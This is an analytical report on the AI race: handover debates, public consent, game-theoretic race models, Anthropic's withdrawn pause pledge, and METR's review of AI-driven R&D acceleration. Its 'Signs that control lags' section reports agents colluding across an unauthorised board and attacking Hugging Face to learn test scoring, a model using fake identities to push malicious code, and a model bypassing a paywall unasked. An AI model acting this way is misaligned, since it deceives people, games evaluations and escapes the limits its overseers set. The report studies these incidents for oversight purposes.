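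Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already accused the industry of expecting a handover without admitting it, an expectation he calls the silent consensus. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He added that agreeing it will happen is not the same as approving of it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not necessarily the company's, Ball imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the money better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong reason to remove them. Once competition forces other firms to follow, people have lost control of the economy without ever voting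 to give it up.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. Mills also mentions a slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

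Amodei called the accusation absurd, and NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints much of his answer. Defenders of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions, he wrote, and the case against them applies word for word to government by AI. He thinks critics confuse governing with doing a job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours automating many jobs because he thinks it will save lives, but accepts that the harms may be too great in some areas. He also accused rival chief executives of offering slogans. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

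The published evidence mostly supports Amodei on the narrow point. The slide isn't in his words, the sources are anonymous, and several of the executives repeating the charge run competing companies. He did tell an interviewer in February that people should turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but a machine can make a medical decision without governing anyone. An example from a 2024 essay is harder to classify. He described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He offered it as one possibility and said the rules could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and finds other Anthropic leaders more explicit.

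Some writers outside the companies openly defend handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be satisfied of that, and she asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. She finds the most concrete account of a handover in *AI 2040*, a plan by AI safety researchers. In San Francisco she met a builder of AI who didn't want a handover but saw no alternative, and who still preferred it to everyone dying.

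Opponents of handover have trouble describing what they would do instead. Will Fithian complained, as Common Dreams reported, that Wang gave no hint of his alternative. Ball did propose restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, according to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his lecture in The Harvard Salient. The Salient's critic replied that this would give a handful of companies a monopoly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak would use AI monitors to keep people in control, but his approach also needs a limit on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

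These difficulties matter because competition pushes the human managers out of Ball's firm, whatever its owners believe. An executive can sincerely reject a handover and still run a company that gradually makes one. Some critics conclude that the only reliable way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence.

### Who is entitled to decide?

AI companies currently decide how fast to develop superintelligence. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa ask why companies should make this decision when they expect it to affect all of civilisation. Voters cannot remove an AI company's board as they can a government.

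Amodei's answer is democratic oversight. In a September interview with CBS, he was wary of giving the technology to any one government, which could abuse it as easily as a company could, and suggested some form of joint governance by elected governments. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a reply to his November denial, objects that this consultation comes too late. It argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build the technology. Anthropic and a non-profit organisation invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but did not ask them whether the product should exist.

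This is a strong objection, though it also applies to earlier inventions such as the internet, which no electorate voted to build. It is stronger for superintelligence because a public that dislikes the result may have no later chance to reject it. An election in one country wouldn't answer the objection. Americans, for example, are about 4 per cent of the people who would live with the outcome, and future generations can't vote.

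Polls give a rough idea of what the public would say. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superintelligence after proof of safety with people who would never accept it, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban.

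Gallup asked a milder question in spring 2025, when it surveyed just over 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. Two organisations with quite different aims have therefore found large majorities willing to give up some speed for safety. But people can want safety rules without wanting a halt, and neither question mentioned that a delay might set back medicine or help China compete with the United States.

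More fundamentally, most people who answer a poll have never had to decide what they would want from a superintelligence, or how many of its decisions they would accept. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to deal with this problem. Organisers give a random sample of citizens balanced briefing material, let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and compare their answers before and after. Such a poll could show what an informed public might want, but its participants would have no authority to bind everyone else. Binding decisions require legislatures and treaties, which are slow. Amodei said in February that he would not yet bring elected bodies into writing Claude's principles because legislation takes so long. At the present pace, companies will make many of the decisions before any legislature can. Slower development would give elected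 bodies time to make them.

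## How can careful people be reckless together?

Each AI company chooses its own speed, but none sets the pace of the whole industry. Managers watch their rivals and decide how cautious they can be without falling behind. If they all do this, the industry can take a risk that each of them would have refused to take alone.

### Two firms and one prize

An invented example shows how careful people can be reckless together. Two firms compete to build a powerful AI system, and winning is worth 100. Each firm can be careful or fast. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time, and a fast winner 25 per cent. If both firms choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast firm always beats a careful one. A firm gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster.

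If both firms are careful, each expects ½ × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If both are fast, each expects ½ × 0.75 × 100 = 37.5. A fast firm with a careful rival expects 75 and leaves the rival with nothing. The table shows what one firm can expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 47.5 | 0 |
| **Firm is fast** | 75 | 37.5 |

Speed has the higher expected payoff in both columns, so both firms choose it and expect 37.5 each, although they could have expected 47.5 each if both had been careful. Their choices raise the chance of disaster from 5 to 25 per cent, even though neither manager has miscalculated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the rival wouldn't help, because a manager who was certain the other firm would be careful would still choose speed.

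So far, the firms lose only the prize in a disaster. Managers who expected to die in it, or to lose their company, would think it much worse than coming second. Suppose, then, that each firm also loses an amount *L* in a disaster, whichever firm causes it. When both are careful, each expects 47.5 − 0.05*L*. A firm that breaks away and goes fast expects 75 − 0.25*L*. Once *L* reaches 137.5, the extra expected loss from going fast, 0.2*L*, at least offsets the extra expected gain of 27.5, so neither firm gains by breaking away and mutual care is stable.

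It is also stable for both firms to race, however large *L* becomes. A firm that slows down while its rival stays fast loses the race and still faces a 25 per cent chance of disaster. It gives up 37.5 without making anyone safer. Two firms that both dread a disaster can therefore keep racing because each expects the other to.

This is an assurance problem, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm wants to be careful if the other is, so what it needs is confidence. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, care is the better choice when

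*p* ≥ 37.5 / (0.2*L* + 10).

To choose caution, a manager must be at least 75 per cent sure that the rival will be careful when *L* is 200, but only slightly more than 34 per cent sure when *L* is 500. Being able to check on rivals matters most here, because a firm that can see its rival being careful will be careful as well.

Checking may also reveal that one firm's managers don't believe in the danger at all. Those managers will choose speed whatever the other firm does, so the worried firm can do no better than race them. *L* also leaves out harm to anyone outside the two firms, so managers who put their own loss at 100 would still race even if the rest of the world stood to lose a million.

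### More teams, and what they know

In reality, there are more than two developers, and each can relax its precautions slightly instead of choosing between two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyses a race of this kind.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when *μ* is small.

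A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity and the loss *L* in the two-firm example describe the same thing. A firm that would gain 100 by winning and lose 137.5 in a disaster has an enmity of 100/237.5, or about 0.42. Teams become more careful if they hate their rivals less or fear disaster more.

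Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the cost balance when

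*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* = 1, two fully hostile teams choose *s* = 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. Five such teams choose *s* = 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the danger depends on how close the race is. A runner-up can overtake a leader who is ahead by *Δ* only by making its own safety more than *Δ* lower than the leader's. To make that gamble unattractive, the leader reduces its safety to *Δ*/*e*, so it can be safe only if its lead is comfortable.

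With *μ* = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception to the effect of adding teams is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

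Armstrong and colleagues varied what teams know about *capability*, and their most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about it. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is consistent with the two-firm example, where being able to check on a rival was so valuable, because those firms need to know about *precautions*. If a firm can confirm that its rival is being careful, it has a reason to be careful too. Rivals can learn about capability from the benchmark scores that companies publish with their new models.

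The paper can't show how much such checking would help, because its teams already predict one another's choices correctly, so none of them races out of mistaken suspicion. It also finds only one level of safety for any given setting, so it misses the possibility that firms are stuck rushing when they could equally well have settled on being careful. The paper describes its model as simple and suggests several refinements, including enmity that varies between teams and a race that unfolds over time.

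The model also assumes that safety only holds a team back. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to be useful, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. If customers refuse to buy unreliable AI, developers have less incentive to neglect safety than the formulas suggest. Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for the real industry, so the percentages in the table show which changes raise the risk, but not how large the risk is.

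### Can a competitor share the blame?

Game theory explains why a manager would choose speed, but it doesn't excuse the choice. Courts have had to decide whether people who take a risk together are responsible for what happens to one of them.

On an October evening in 1961, three men who had spent the day drinking wine in a Boston rooming house played Russian roulette. James Marshall went first and survived, as did James Atencio after him. Stewart Britch went third and died. The survivors argued in effect that each man had played a separate game. In *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected this argument and upheld their convictions for manslaughter. The judges wrote that the two men may have had no duty to stop Britch from playing, but they did have a duty not to join in, and that a jury could find "mutual encouragement in a joint enterprise".

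The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had reached the opposite result in a street-racing case, *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961). A driver had accepted a challenge to race on a rural highway at 70 to 90 miles an hour. His challenger pulled out to overtake, drove head-on into a truck and was killed. The court thought the survivor had obviously been reckless, but it reversed his conviction for involuntary manslaughter, reasoning that his driving was not a direct enough cause of the death because the other man had chosen to swerve. Justice Eagen dissented, arguing that the survivor had helped to create the danger and that anyone could have foreseen the attempt to pass.

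The Massachusetts judges thought *Root* was different because much in a road race depends on the driver's skill, whereas Russian roulette is a matter of luck. An AI executive would no doubt say that building AI is a matter of skill. Even so, *Root* is a poor precedent for the companies, because the man who died in it was one of the racers, while most victims of an AI disaster would be bystanders.

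Pennsylvania's courts later dealt with a race that killed a bystander. In 1996, two brothers raced through a Pittsburgh street where the limit was 25 miles an hour. One of them, driving at 70 or more, hit and killed a motorist who was making a U-turn. In *Commonwealth v. Jackson* (1999), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania upheld the other brother's convictions, including the one for involuntary manslaughter, even though his car hit nothing. The judges distinguished *Root* because the driver who died in that case had caused his own death, and they found that a fatal accident in the brothers' race was entirely foreseeable.

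The cases support a narrow moral claim that a competitor can share the blame for harm a rival directly causes. They don't make AI companies criminally liable. The brothers had agreed to race, which was illegal, whereas AI companies compete lawfully and most would deny having agreed to race.

The philosopher Virginia Held went further in a 1970 paper, arguing that even strangers who have agreed to nothing can be responsible together. In one of her examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a bleeding leg that needs a tourniquet. They can't agree on what to do first, or even on how to decide, so they do nothing. Held thought such a group was to blame for failing to organise itself to make decisions, though perhaps not for failing to carry out the rescue, since it had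 no way of deciding what to do.

The encyclopedia's article describes this as puzzling. The pedestrians aren't an organisation, so any blame falls on each of them separately, and one sensible person willing to take charge would have been enough. Schmid (2016) raises a different difficulty in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. He imagines passengers on an underground train watching a bully who is too strong for any of them to tackle alone. One passenger asks the others for help, and they look away. The group has failed, but it would be unfair to blame the passenger who tried.

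Schmid also discusses a hypothetical case from Sara Rachel Chant that is closer to an AI race. Three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up the last sip in his flask, but whoever lowers his gun may be shot. Chant holds that none of the three is individually responsible for the child's death, but that they are responsible together.

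On Held's view, a company could be blameless for failing to stop alone but still be to blame if it did nothing to make a joint stop possible. AI companies have less excuse than her pedestrians, who had only minutes to organise themselves, because the companies know who their rivals are and have had years. Executives who publicly ask for coordination are a little like Schmid's passenger, except that he wasn't taking part in the beating, while their companies are still in the race.

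The blame belongs to the AI companies, and to individuals in them according to their roles, rather than to "the AI industry" as a whole. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit to argue that a group can be responsible in its own right only if it can judge its choices morally and act on those judgements, has access to the information it needs, and has real control over what it chooses. A well-organised company can meet all of these conditions, but the industry can't, because it has no board or other procedure for making decisions.

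Competition can make it expensive for a company to slow down, but the company still has a choice. Some companies delayed models or paused work on their own in 2026.

List also shows how a single organisation can do something that none of its members supports. He uses a court of three judges, but the same thing could happen at an invented AI company. Its three directors agree to release a model only if the tests are sound, the safeguards work and the staff can shut the model down. Each director doubts a different one of these:

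| | Tests sound? | Safeguards work? | Can shut it down? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors would unanimously reject the release if they voted on it directly, but if they vote on each condition separately, all three pass and the company releases the model. A company that has different teams approve different parts of a safety case could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

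Afterwards it might be hard to find anyone to blame. List's real example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List suggests that powerful organisations in high-stakes fields should have to show, before being licensed, that they have procedures which make them fit to be held responsible. This would help assign blame within a company but wouldn't address the race between companies.

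### What AI companies have said and done

People inside the companies describe their situation in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI capability may soon grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

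The signatories include Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sutskever added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance problem, where a firm will hold back only if it believes that others would too.

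But the statement asks only for the option of buying time, and signing it didn't commit any company to slowing down. We also can't tell from it whether the companies face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma. In both, the companies would rather all be careful than all rush, so their employees could sincerely ask for help in getting there. We would see the difference only when a company that could see its rivals being careful had to decide whether to be careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would still gain by rushing, so checking on rivals would not be enough, and somebody would also have to penalise any company that broke away.

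A promise that Anthropic withdrew is more revealing, because keeping it might have been expensive. In 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. The company removed that commitment in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

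Anthropic explained its narrower safety pledge by saying that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

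People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, maintains that the company had always kept the right to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In the post's LessWrong discussion, a commenter considered an earlier statement about delaying AI when safeguards weren't ready, and thought it would be odd to read that as a promise to delay only if everyone else did.

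The two-firm example helps test Anthropic's reasoning. A firm that stays in the race at a careful speed loses to a fast rival and doesn't reduce the risk, as Anthropic argued. But if the firm openly leaves the race for good, its rival has nobody left to beat. The rival then expects 95 from being careful and only 75 from being fast, so it slows down. This works only with a single rival, and Anthropic has several, who would still be racing one another if it left. Its argument is therefore sound, provided that its departure wouldn't have persuaded any of them to stop.

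That doesn't prove the company needed to drop the pledge altogether. An assurance problem calls for a conditional promise to pause if the others do and everyone can check. A company that pledges to pause unconditionally could lose the race without getting its rivals to pause, but withdrawing the pledge gives them one less reason to expect restraint. Outsiders also can't tell how much the stated reason mattered, because a company that simply wanted to release more models could have given the same one.

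Amodei (2026) thinks competition can make companies more careful as well as less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls this the "Race to the Top", by which he means setting an example and letting market forces spread it, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit says that some responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can sometimes exert similar pressure.

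This is Amodei's account of his own company, and he gives no figures for how often the strategy has worked. He admits that the race to the bottom is real. He also admits a tension in the strategy, since a company has the most influence when it leads the field, but leading makes the whole field go faster.

Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the two-firm example shows how strong it would have to be. Suppose recruits and customers give a careful firm an extra reward, whether or not it wins the race. Even if *L* is zero, a reward above 27.5 keeps two careful firms careful. To draw a firm out of a race that has already started, the reward must be above 37.5, which is more than a third of the prize.

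Practices that require little sacrifice should therefore spread more easily than those that require a lot, and recent events fit that pattern. Amodei notes that since Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators, a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic has, however, given up its promise to pause. A company that admits evaluators loses some privacy, but one that pauses could lose the race, and a better reputation among recruits is unlikely to make up for that.

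## Is AI advancing faster than safety work and oversight?

Competition explains why AI companies hurry, but their hurry is dangerous only if AI is gaining ability faster than people are learning to control it and oversee the companies that build it. Researchers can measure the growth of AI's abilities in several ways, but they have no comparable measure of safety. The evidence that control is falling behind therefore comes from incidents, outside reviews and the companies' own admissions.

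### METR's review of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. The data included figures on compute and staffing, and benchmark scores (results on standard test tasks) for unreleased models. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

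The public part of this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

An index like this has no natural unit. If one model can do medium-difficulty tasks and its successor can also do hard ones, the rise in the score depends on how far apart the statistician places "medium" and "hard". When METR varied its assumptions about the spread of difficulty, the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, so it makes the result look firmer than it is.

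The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so almost any recovery would have looked like acceleration.

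But the review did answer a doubt that careful observers raised in the spring about whether the speed-up would last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Claude Mythos was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that couldn't be sustained. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It also saw scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and these made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

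The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise is weak evidence by itself, but it makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

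### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Employees claim much larger gains for themselves. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They had reported half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight. In notes on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) had already explained that such answers run high partly because people take on extra tasks that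 AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

Even a real twelvefold gain would not make the company twelve times faster. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes on desk work and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the desk work 12 times faster, the project takes

½ + ½ × 1/12 ≈ 0.54

of its former time, so research moves about 1.85 times as fast. Instant desk work would only double the pace. The even split is invented, and a different one would give a different answer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess about the real relationship, which is that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double overall progress. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, apparently requires about eight times. On either conversion, a true twelvefold gain would have more than doubled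 the pace, so the polls are probably too high.

The cause of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In September the company still found no sustained doubling due to AI. METR's estimate of "twice as fast" does not necessarily contradict this, because it covers every cause, including new staff. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra pace, a company moving at twice its old speed would have reached only 1.8 times its old speed through AI alone. For AI alone to double the pace, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one, which is above METR's central estimate but well inside the range it considers possible.

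So the two findings can both be right. METR objects to how Anthropic reported a number so close to the threshold. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a value above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

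On 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document dated one day earlier, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the earlier document is about a single model. Investors and the public learned of the crossing about three months after the company had privately called it plausible.

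Anthropic also reported in September that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection relies on a short period of rapid growth, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Managers presumably hand over the easiest work first, so Claude may take over the remaining three-quarters more slowly. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

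### A measure that ran out

METR tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year. Its January 2026 update showed a much faster rise, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the doubling time at about four months. That would multiply the horizon by eight in a year.

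In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can use this measure to check whether progress sped up again over the summer. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in most jobs.

A forum post about the January update, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027 because companies couldn't keep increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR's autumn review gives no sign of that slowdown at Anthropic, at least on benchmark scores.

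Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published a record of how the *perplexity* of its models had improved in the first stage of training, and urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. It can still track progress after models have learned to answer all the questions on a benchmark, but a lower perplexity doesn't show which dangerous things a model has become able to do.

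### Signs that control lags

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Amodei likened the swarm to a "fanatically devoted collective".

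OpenAI took until 20 July to discover that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July and which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, as it existed up to 21 July, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

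Anthropic has also had smaller incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as far back as April. According to Bot Mutiny, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, though the institute found no evidence of harm outside the test. In another case, Claude got around a paywall to collect Georgia's vote totals for an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude accessed no records of individual voters.

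None of these cases amounts to loss of control as researchers use the term, because people could still stop the systems and did. Most of them also happened in security tests, where the task is to attack something, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office assistant would misbehave. The growing list of incidents does not show that models are becoming less safe, because companies now run far more agents than a year ago and disclose more of what goes wrong. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs went well. The Georgia case is minor but harder to dismiss because it arose in routine work.

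The July attack is better evidence about supervision than about motives. Isolating agents and restricting them to permitted targets are basic requirements, and a leading company failed to do either for hundreds of agents at once. It also took a week to discover that it was the source of the attack. If models become able to do more damage in a week, the same delay will be more dangerous even if the models behave no worse.

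Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is currently low, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment running through all its behaviour without the company knowing. But if a model did have such hidden misalignment, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limit of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

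Outside reviewers have been more willing to accept such conclusions than the evidence for them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought Anthropic had failed to show this, because the company relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

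The November review had better access, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, in remarks reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants the industry to slow down. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust a handful of reviewers who depend on Anthropic for access to answer the most important safety question about the company. METR acknowledged that it could lose such access in future if it criticised the redactions.

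Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that split. The check would have been the review's closest thing to a direct comparison of the two efforts.

Oversight has improved, since no company had previously given outsiders this much data about its research. Alignment research has advanced too. But Amodei evidently thinks safety work needs time to catch up. A few weeks after the review came out, he delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, WPXI reported.

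### Will the acceleration feed itself?

A company can get a large boost from AI without setting off an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of models takes 50 per cent more research than the one before, and the latest took 12 months. If each generation also makes research 80 per cent faster, the next takes 10 months and the one after it a little over 8. If each makes research only 20 per cent faster, the next takes 15 months and the one after it almost 19, because the speedup is too small to offset the extra research needed.

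In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this feedback for METR, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Cunningham and his co-authors concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's later review, which found a doubled pace, makes the question more urgent but doesn't refute this conclusion, because a single doubling could be a boost that levels off. METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, data or compute that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its understanding of these limits changed several times during the review and it isn't confident about them.

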